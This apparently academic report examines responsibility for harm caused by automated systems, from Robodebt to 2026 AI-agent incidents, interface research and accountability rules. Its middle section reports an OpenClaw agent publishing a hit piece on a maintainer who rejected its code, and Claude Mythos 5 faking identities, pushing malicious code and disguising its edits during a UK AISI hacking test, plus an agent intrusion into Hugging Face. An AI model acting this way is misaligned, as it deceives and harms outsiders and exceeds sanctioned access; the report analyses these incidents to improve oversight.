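Like the theories of organised harm, inquiries start from cases that went badly wrong, so they can't show how often distance or divided work leads to harm. If officials had heeded the 2014 legal advice, they would have rejected the Robodebt proposal, and no commissioner would have asked whether the people who drafted it cared about welfare recipients. Investigators also know which warnings turned out to be right, while an official reading one of them in an email in 2015 had to distinguish it from warnings that turned out to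 be wrong.

Testimony is also biased. Witnesses have reputations to protect, and Withnell gave the anti-corruption investigators a different account from the one he had given the Royal Commission. Others may have reasons to stay silent. In July 2026, a staff member at Services Australia (formerly Human Services) alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Colleagues who believe her may be less willing to testify at the next inquiry.

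One useful comparison is between Robodebt and the manual reviews it replaced. The officers who did those reviews also worked in a large bureaucracy under ministers who wanted to recover overpayments, but they used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. A large organisation with divided work could evidently run a more careful process. Robodebt removed most of the officers' contact with recipients, but it also greatly increased the number of cases, made recipients disprove their debts, and came with a savings target of more than $1 billion. Because these changes happened together, the comparison can't show how much harm that contact had prevented.

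## Incidents caused by deployed AI agents

This section describes three incidents from 2026 in which AI agents acted against outsiders. In one, a private individual had put an agent to work on open-source software. In the other two, organisations were testing how well AI models could hack, and the agents went after real targets. Those agents were not deployed in the usual sense, but the testers made the same kinds of choices as a deployer about permissions, safeguards and supervision. Nobody has yet published emails or sworn testimony about the incidents, and most of the evidence comes from statements by the people and organisations involved, who chose what to disclose.

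### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The rejection was routine. According to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), agents had been flooding the project with poor code, so the maintainers required every change to have a person who could show that they understood it. Shambaugh had also written up this task for beginners to learn from. The agent responded to the rejection by researching him and publishing a 1,100-word attack on its own blog.

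The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software to which Nguyen and colleagues applied their framework. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work. To protect their personal data, the operator gave the agent its own accounts and ran it on an isolated virtual machine. They also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. None of these precautions protected the strangers whose projects the agent would work on.

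MJ Rathbun's operator supervised the agent through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Those reports were a chance to notice a dispute with a real person. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents fail. The agents rarely took the initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this. If MJ Rathbun was similar, it asked its operator for instructions by default, and the operator gave up that contact by telling it not to ask.

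The operator preferred to follow the agent's work by reading its blog. This was a poor way to supervise the agent, because it could also do harm through the blog, and the operator said they had not read the attack before it appeared. An agent's own reports can also be wrong. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

The agent's configuration file, written in plain English, described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. The file also prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, then added that "Everything else is fair game". It did not instruct the agent to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of them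 and the agent added others. Whoever wrote them, the operator left the agent running in public without checking how its instructions had changed.

The operator may still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the post at 20%, and that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session at 5%. His evidence includes a record of the agent's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. The record is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weak evidence about its instructions, since the operator could have sent a message at any time.

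The operator's conduct afterwards is easier to judge. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. The operator let it run for six days. Meanwhile, Shambaugh publicly asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, nobody could identify the operator for over a week, and during that time the agent was the only visible party.

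The operator could have stopped the program at any moment during those six days and mentioned no colleagues, so neither lack of power nor a large team explains the failure to act. Fear of exposure might explain the operator's silence, but switching the agent off would not have revealed who owned it. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The case suggests that one person with full control and a clear report of the harm can still fail to act, at least when that person is anonymous and the victim is a stranger.

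The operator's eventual apology was conditional, although Shambaugh had already described the harm in public. "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," the operator wrote, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator also told the agent that "we had good intentions". By saying "we", the operator treated the software as a partner in the decision, much as participants in the Jena experiment felt less responsible when they shared a choice with a computer.

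### The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that measures what new AI models could do in the wrong hands. In July 2026, it was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35.

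In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but credited this to the caution of people outside the institute and acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

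Before the test began, AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. Both choices served the test's purpose of measuring what a capable attacker could do with the model. But AISI wrote that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the staff had the option of running the test with more limited access.

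Other failings were closer to oversights. Nobody told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had not thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect its users' intentions and limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with the right instructions. Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene when the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The security team noticed only on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

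AISI relied partly on how the developers had trained the agents to keep them from attacking people. The developers let AISI switch off their filters as a trusted testing partner, and presumably relied on it to contain the models. As in the refund case, each side had some reason to expect the other's precautions to be enough.

Anthropic's first public statement was fairly general. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, and Anthropic promised to investigate. By October, it was more direct about its own product, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting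 incident* (2026) also records that internet access was deliberate and the usual safeguards were off.

UK AISI published its own analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It treats the model's behaviour as one cause of the incident, but adds that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI did not use the model's failings to excuse its own.

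The accompanying technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, makes it harder to blame the test settings alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. Anthropic is therefore responsible for a dangerous tendency in its model, but AISI is no less responsible for containing it, since such tests are meant to find dangerous tendencies.

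### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, but was still checking whether any customers' data was affected. Its staff had detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools, but didn't know whose agent it was.

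Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation. The agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

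For almost two weeks after the first announcement, outsiders also learned more about the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI's own update that day consisted of seven bullet points and a promise to publish more after an internal review, according to Fortune (2026). A company needs time to establish what happened, and a hasty account might have been wrong.

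OpenAI later gave a full account in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which found that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the agent's behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI evidently had a suitable safeguard but ran the test without it. As with AISI, the builders had the means to prevent harm. It remains unclear whether the staff who ran the test had the authority to add the safeguard, or whether anyone suggested it.

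The intrusion prompted other searches. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. An outside partner had built all four evaluations. The partner told the model in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

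In these cases nobody meant to give the agent internet access, whereas AISI did so on purpose. The difference affects how much blame the people involved deserve, but it hardly matters to the systems' owners. Dividing the work between two companies may also have helped the error persist. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual hacking safeguards, and the partner supplied the environment that was supposed to make this safe. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

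### How the parties described what happened

Statements about AI agents can shift responsibility from people to the agent, much as Bandura's driver blamed a telephone pole for striking his car. An agent is a much more plausible culprit than a pole. Accounts of the same test differed widely on who was responsible. The Record wrote that Anthropic's agent had deceived people "all without human instruction", while the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". After the Hugging Face intrusion, the headline of Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) presented the model as the culprit, although the article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in much less dramatic terms.

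| Phrase | Who or what acts | What the phrase leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" (the operator, quoted by Shambaugh) | The agent | The operator's instruction to respond without asking |
| "all without human instruction" (The Record) | The agent | The decision to give it internet access |
| "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison) | AISI | The model's part in choosing whom to deceive |
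| "we had intentionally permitted internet access" (UK AISI) | AISI | Which staff agreed to it |
| "Internet access was deliberately enabled" (Anthropic) | Nobody | Who enabled it, though the next words refer to AISI's usual practice |
| "due to a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment" (Anthropic) | An error | Who made the error, and who should have checked |
| "We had a significant security incident" (Altman, quoted by Fatimah) | OpenAI, as something that happened to it | The decision to reduce the safeguards |

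Short phrases always leave something out, and most of these writers supplied the missing facts elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed the reduced safeguards, for example, and The Record made clear that AISI was running a test. The operator's sentence may also be true, but it explains the attack by the agent's decision, when the operator's own decisions explain why nobody was in a position to stop it.

Mental language is hard to avoid when describing agents. Shapira and colleagues use phrases such as "the agent decided" but define them as shorthand for behaviour they could observe, and reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions. In each case, they also identify the owner, the model's provider and anyone else giving instructions. An incident statement could likewise describe what both the people and the agent did, without using either to excuse the other. For example, it could say that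 AISI staff gave the agent open internet access and switched off its filters, and that the agent then invented people to deceive a maintainer.

The passive phrases are less serious than they look, because any reader of Anthropic's assessment would know that AISI ran the test. AISI frankly used "we" when it wrote that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But it made this admission as an institution and did not say whether reviewing the judgement was anybody's job, which leaves open Kelman's question of who is responsible for what.

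Nobody seems to have tested whether the wording of an incident statement changes whom the public blames, since Hou and colleagues varied only the background reading. The OpenClaw case is weak evidence that presentation matters. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog instead of his account or the original discussion. But the blog and his account differed in much more than wording, and he was counting comments about himself.

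### Who accepted responsibility

A reporter did accept full responsibility in the OpenClaw affair, but for a different mistake. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the cause, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Readers responded with more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh saw this as the system working, because readers knew whom to be angry with and which rule the reporter had broken.

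The reporter and the operator each let a machine publish falsehoods about the same man without checking them. The reporter had a name, an employer and a place in a profession that treats invented quotations as a serious offence, while the operator had none of these at stake. One pair of cases can't show that being identifiable explains why they behaved differently, and the reporter may have been more conscientious. But the contrast fits Bovens's account, in which people who expect to answer to a forum behave differently from people who don't.

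The organisations did more than the operator. AISI informed GitHub, contacted other people the agents had affected and arranged an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It has since promised real-time monitoring, tighter network controls and a rule that staff must justify any internet access. OpenAI identified itself when Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. Anthropic disclosed the January incident even though its first search had missed it, and notified everyone affected.

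These disclosures were also in the organisations' interests. Investigators might have traced the agents anyway, and a company caught concealing an attack looks far worse than one that reports it. The disclosures are still evidence that staff were not simply indifferent, because they had to search for incidents that nobody had complained about. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires more than disclosure. METR can ask hard questions, but it has no official power to punish, and voluntary statements do not settle who is liable for the damage.

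### Motives and frequency

None of these statements shows what individual builders or testers were thinking before things went wrong. For example, AISI's admission that it failed to reconsider internet access is consistent with three explanations. The staff may never have pictured a maintainer at the other end of the connection, which would be moral distance. Each may have assumed that a colleague was reviewing the settings, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Or someone may have objected but been too junior to prevail, which would be a lack of power. The Robodebt investigators could distinguish between such possibilities only because they had drafts, emails and compelled testimony.

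The operator's account is more personal but less reliable. It includes actual messages and suggests the operator's state of mind, but the operator is anonymous and has a reason to understate their involvement. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub to check it against.

The incidents also can't show how often agents harm outsiders. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and its wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found only the four already known. The rates differ enormously because they measure different things. AISI gave its agents a very difficult task with open internet access, while Anthropic's wider search included huge numbers of records in which the model may never have been able to reach a real system. The wider search could also have missed incidents that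 left no signs of internet access, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts in which software had found such signs.

AISI has also been searching its old records. It had scanned around 40,000 by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Even a perfect search would reveal little about ordinary use, where developers normally leave the safeguards on and far more people give the instructions.

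Researchers lack even a reliable count of the agents run by private individuals. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. But Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity there. Counting the victims is no easier. Shambaugh already knew that his attacker was an agent, knew roughly how OpenClaw agents worked, and had the time and expertise to spend hours that day drafting a reply. Someone without those advantages might never find out why strangers had turned against them.

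All three incidents came to light because the agents did something conspicuous. One published an attack under its own name, another set off a security alert, and the third broke into a company with a capable security team. If an agent wrongly refused 1,000 refunds a month, its mistakes would look like normal business to everyone except the customers. A collection of incident reports will therefore overrepresent conspicuous misconduct relative to the harm agents do by performing their ordinary work badly.

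## Tests of interfaces that show people the consequences of their choices

A wrong refusal looks routine to the refund agent's operator partly because her screen shows it as another completed request. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm their decisions cause. She was writing mainly about weapons and medical systems. For example, she objected to military planning software that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because the dog could make planning deadly strikes feel like play.

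Cummings's medical example was APACHE, a program that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it to advise doctors, but Cummings feared that overworked staff would come to follow it automatically and tell themselves that the computer had decided to end life support. A moral buffer is a feature of the tool that makes it easier for people to morally disengage, in Bandura's sense.

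Cummings supported her argument with examples, and partly with Milgram's experiments, but did not test it. She wrote that 70% of Milgram's participants refused when they could see the learner, but that figure is for participants who also had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate. When the learner was only in the same room, 60% refused. The difference is small but relevant here because a screen can let people see someone but not touch them.

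### Sense of agency when a machine does the work

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people feel less like the cause of an outcome as a machine takes over more of the work. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated flight and had to avoid other aircraft. In the least automated version, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In each successive version, the computer took over one more of these steps, until the participants only watched.

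After each manoeuvre, participants learned from a message whether it had worked, and they estimated the delay between the command and the message. After every nine manoeuvres, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused those manoeuvres. With each step that the computer took over, participants judged the delays to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause.

The ratings are unsurprising, because the participants did have less control. It would be more worrying if people who only watched had felt that they were flying the plane. The experiment shows that people notice when automation takes control away from them, but it doesn't show that they stop caring about the outcome.

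The time estimates rely on temporal binding, which Caspar and colleagues also used. Temporal binding is the tendency for the delay after a voluntary act to seem shorter than it is. A 2019 study by Suzuki and colleagues raised some of the doubt about whether it measures a sense of agency. The delay seemed shorter to people who watched a virtual hand press a button, by about as much as it did to people who pressed the button themselves.

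Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to repeat that result and couldn't. In their first experiment, 26 people judged the delay to be 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button and 335 when a virtual hand did. Silver, Tatler and colleagues, in *Method matters*, had some online participants type an estimate of each delay and others reproduce it by pressing a key twice, and the two methods often gave opposite patterns. A change in binding alone is therefore weak evidence that an interface has altered anyone's sense of agency. Berberian and colleagues' conclusion is safer because the ratings and the time estimates agreed.

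### Showing what the machine intends

Several researchers have tried to restore people's sense of agency by having automated systems explain their planned actions. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues showed people supervising a simulated aircraft what the system was about to do, and these people accepted the system more readily and performed better. They also felt more in control, according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review by Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022). In *Sense of Agency in Human*, a conference poster on simulated self-driving, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) reported that drivers' sense of agency was highest when the car explained both its immediate and longer-term planned actions.

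In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants steered around obstacles, sometimes with a display of how confident the system was in its choice. The display strengthened their sense of agency. Taking away their freedom to choose the direction also strengthened it, which is the reverse of what Berberian and colleagues found.

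Success may explain the difference. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes an experiment in which people used two keys to move a dot to a target. When a computer secretly blocked moves that would have taken it away from the target, people did better and felt more in control of the dot. Pagliari and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the feeling persisted even when participants knew the computer was helping.

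Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that illusions of control raise ethical questions, although such illusions may keep operators alert. A screen that explained each refusal before the agent sent it might make the marketplace's overseer feel in charge of decisions she cannot prevent. If the refusals became a scandal, others would blame her for them, making her a moral crumple zone, and she would also blame herself.

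The outcomes in these experiments are also poor measures of oversight. Accepting more of a system's actions improves oversight only if the system is right, and avoiding simulated obstacles is weak evidence of how people treat a customer.

### Tools that help builders imagine harm

Developers often write down what could go wrong with a model, but they tend to list technical problems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks developers describe in public documentation with researchers' lists and reports of actual harm. Both developers and researchers gave too little attention to harms that depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

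Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed *Farsight*, a tool that shows people the possible harms of a new application while they are still writing its prompt. Farsight compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning symbol if it finds similar ones. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with those reports and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. In the full version, the builder can also edit every branch of a diagram that leads from the application to its uses, then to the people affected, and finally to the harms they might suffer.

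Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then worked on a different application with either the full tool, a version without the diagram, or a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used the full tool named 2.4 more harms than at first, and those who had used the version without the diagram named 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference.

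The additional harms were not noticeably more likely or more severe. Seven raters scored them without knowing which tool each participant had used, but the raters barely agreed with one another, so a change in quality could easily have gone undetected. Most participants had begun their search for harms with the ways the software could fail, but after using Farsight more of them began with the people who would use it. One moved from thinking about how to protect the company to thinking about users. This is some of the most direct evidence that an interface can make builders think about people they will never meet, at least for the ten minutes after they use it.

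To prevent a harm, a builder who has named it still has to take it seriously, know of a remedy, have the authority to apply it, and apply it. Wang and colleagues measured only the naming of harms. Some participants mentioned remedies, such as letting people appeal when the software removed their posts, but the researchers did not check whether any product changed or follow up months later.

Farsight also offered no help with remedies, which some participants found upsetting. One was glad to know about possible misuse but felt "I can't do much about it". Another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", which a long list of harms might use up. These reactions are consistent with builders being limited more by a lack of power than by a lack of concern.

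### Reaching people who don't volunteer

People who volunteer to test an ethics tool may already care more about ethics than their colleagues do. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a company whose governance team had prepared templates and training for responsible AI (RAI), but most data scientists ignored them. One developer said she would use the templates only if she had to, and one team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

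Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write "sticky stories", which are short, surprising accounts of severe harm from the kind of system the reader is building. In one, software for scheduling repairs gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he is trapped in it for hours. In a study with 29 practitioners, most of them not advocates for responsible AI, people who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm.

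These effects are large for people who would normally just tick the box. But the study measured attention and ideas and, like the Farsight study, did not track changes to products. The method also favours dramatic harms. A story about a thousand people who each lose a small refund would be dull, and a team that has just read about the man in the lift might look for something equally shocking and miss the empty field.

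Farsight's users rated its news reports relatively low, partly because some had little to do with their prompts. Newer tools are designed to give more relevant examples. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing features match those of a particular product. *AI LEGO* (2025) gives colleagues who are not AI developers a checklist for each stage of development and uses a language model to suggest who might be affected. Including those colleagues could matter more than the suggestions, since a customer-service manager may already know which refusals people complain about.

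### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses an agent before it takes a step, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, until somebody allows or rejects that step. Many products also let the user approve all later actions of the same kind. In software development, a pull request similarly lets a colleague review a whole set of code changes before they become part of the product.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's prompts. Those users weren't necessarily careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes may be harmless. Similarly, the refund agent refuses 20,000 requests a month, 1,000 of them wrongly, so an overseer who approved every refusal without reading it would be right 95% of the time. To find out whether she was reading them, the marketplace could include some refusals that it already knew to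 be wrong and count how many she caught.

Carefully reading 20,000 refusals a month, at one minute each, would also take 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. At five seconds each, the reviews would take 28 hours, but nobody can check a courier's delivery history that quickly. A manager who wants both human approval and low costs will be tempted to allow only five seconds for each refusal.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes quick approval more dangerous. Cummings describes an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed an automated aid's incorrect advice, although they could have checked it against other information that contradicted it. In a later flight-simulator experiment, people made fewer such errors when they had to justify their performance. An approval prompt that displays the agent's recommendation and a large "Approve"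 button gives an overseer little reason to look further.

Reviewers have more and more to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. If reviewers have no more time than before, each pull request gets half as much attention. The steady reversal rate is reassuring, but with twice as many pull requests, it still means twice as many reversals. It also covers only faults that somebody noticed, so it might miss a change that quietly costs customers money.

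### Choices that nobody notices

Reviewers can reject only what they recognise as a choice. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent asked to add a feature also determines how long the software keeps users' data, whether it logs personal details, and whether blind people can use the new screen. The reviewer sees only code, so even after she approves it, "nobody may have made these choices deliberately".

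Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and drew up questions for researchers. One question, which nobody has answered yet, is whether developers who rely on coding agents for a long time become less able or less willing to notice ethical issues. If they do, the cause would be their reliance on the agents, not distance from users or lack of authority. A developer could know her customers well and have full power to reject a change, and still approve a harmful default because it looked like an ordinary line of code.

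Cheong and colleagues advise naming the kinds of choice that an agent must refer to a person, keeping pull requests small enough for one reviewer to read, and having each one list every choice the task left open. Suppose a coding agent had written the courier plugin. The fault might be one short line of code that returns an empty value. The list of open choices would describe it as "When the courier's record is missing, the plugin returns an empty field", which might well lead a reviewer to ask what happens to the customer. They say that none of this advice has been tested with software teams.

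### The signature at the top of the form

An intervention needs to be tested even if the theory behind it is sensible and many organizations have adopted it. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign an honesty declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. Their explanation was that signing first reminds people of their moral standards before they can lie. Government agencies adopted the idea.

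In 2020, a team that included all the original authors published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five new experiments with 4,559 people in total and repeated one of the original experiments with 1,235 more. Signing first made no difference in any of them. The following year, the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in the original paper's largest study, on car-insurance customers, and the journal retracted the original paper.

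The new experiments compared signing at the top of the form with signing at the bottom, so they don't show that signing has no effect. But having an engineer tick a box before each release to confirm that she has considered the people affected relies on much the same theory, so a company can't assume that adding the box makes anybody more careful.

### A screen for the refund agent

Suppose the marketplace redesigns the page where the operator sets the agent's refund policy. The simplest design is a dial that runs from "accuracy" to "savings" and shows nothing about customers. A more demanding design makes her write a rule for each situation. If the courier's record is missing, for example, she has to choose whether the agent pays, asks for a photograph, passes the case to a person or refuses. The page then shows how many customers the agent would have refused last month under that rule,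 with some of their messages.

| Part of the page | Nearest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Goal dial | In the dice experiments, far fewer people were honest with a dial than with explicit rules | Operators who set policy for an employer |
| Explicit rules | About three-quarters of the people who wrote rules for the dice game were honest | Whether writing a rule makes an operator notice a missing record |
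| Number of customers refused | A preview of an algorithm's dice reports did not significantly reduce cheating | A count of people instead of dice |
| Customers' messages | Visible distress affected people even when they knew it was simulated, but hearing screams through a wall barely reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments | Real complaints, shown to someone who can change the rule |

The software cannot identify which refusals are wrong, a practical problem that none of the experiments had to solve. If it could, it would pay those customers. Somebody therefore has to check a sample by hand. If staff checked 400 random refusals and found 20 wrong ones, the page could report an estimate of 1,000 people wrongly refused each month, with a margin of error from roughly 600 to 1,400. The operator would then see a number of people instead of an error rate of 0.5%, although both describe the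 same fault.

The messages also need to be chosen carefully. Since 19 in 20 refusals are correct, a page showing ten random refused customers would include no wrong refusals about 60% of the time. The operator might reasonably conclude that most people who complain know they have no valid claim. If the page showed only customers whose courier record was missing, she would see the people the fault affects.

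The marketplace could test the page by randomly assigning one of these designs to each operator and having independent staff count the wrong refusals three months later. It should separately study operators who lack permission to change the rules, measuring whether they report the fault and whether anyone with the authority to fix it does.

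## Evidence on accountability rules for builders and deployers

A page showing the operator how many customers her rule would refuse helps only if she reads it. Accountability rules could give her a reason to, because somebody may later ask her to explain her rule and penalise her for a bad answer.

### When having to explain improves judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to an audience. The prospect of doing so made people more careful and self-critical mainly when they learned of it before making up their minds and did not know what the audience wanted to hear. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result.

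Without these conditions, people find easier ways to satisfy an audience. Those who know its opinion tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves look for arguments in their own defence. Suppose an independent reviewer will ask an engineer what happens when a courier's record is missing. Hearing this before she chooses a default gives her a reason to find out, but if the question comes after the default has caused a month of wrong refusals, she has a reason to defend it.

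Extra effort doesn't always help either. In some of the experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything they were given. A builder who must justify every release might write a longer safety report and still overlook the empty field.

Most of this research took place in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When they felt accountable to people, they sometimes emphasised whatever those people would accept rather than the most accurate information. An engineer usually answers to a product manager, not to customers, so stricter accountability inside a company could simply make her focus more on the launch date.

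### Accountability for process and for outcomes

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or only for its result (outcome accountability). For example, a reviewer at the marketplace could ask the operator how she tested her rule for missing records, or could count the customers the rule wrongly refused.

Psychologists have generally preferred process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992), for example, found that people who had to justify how they made decisions put less additional money into a failing product than people who had to answer for its results. A company that has publicly launched an agent faces a similar temptation to keep investing, since withdrawing the agent means admitting a mistake.

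*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) offers better evidence for holding people accountable for outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast. Forecasters held accountable for both made better forecasts than the reasoning group and shared knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group.

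Outcome accountability suits forecasting because it soon becomes clear who was right. At the marketplace, nobody knows which refusals were wrong until a sample is checked by hand, while the money saved appears in the accounts immediately. A manager who holds the operator accountable for "outcomes" will probably mean the savings. Process accountability can go wrong just as easily. One team in Nahar and colleagues' study filled in its ethics templates only after finishing the work.

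These studies show that having to answer to someone changes what people do, for better or worse, but they don't show this for people who build software for strangers. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), written for American intelligence agencies, calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends introducing it through controlled field trials. AI companies could run such trials by varying what reviewers ask different teams.

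### Bankers with named duties

Britain has tried individual accountability on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It warned that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". In response, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

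The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, describes the regime in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The most senior posts, such as head of finance or head of operations, carry defined duties, and a regulator must approve each person who takes one. The firm writes a statement of that person's responsibilities and a map of its management structure. It must also assign responsibility for certain areas, including outsourcing and whistleblowing, to someone on the senior team. Managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the business in their charge. The next tier of staff does not need a regulator's approval, but the firm must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

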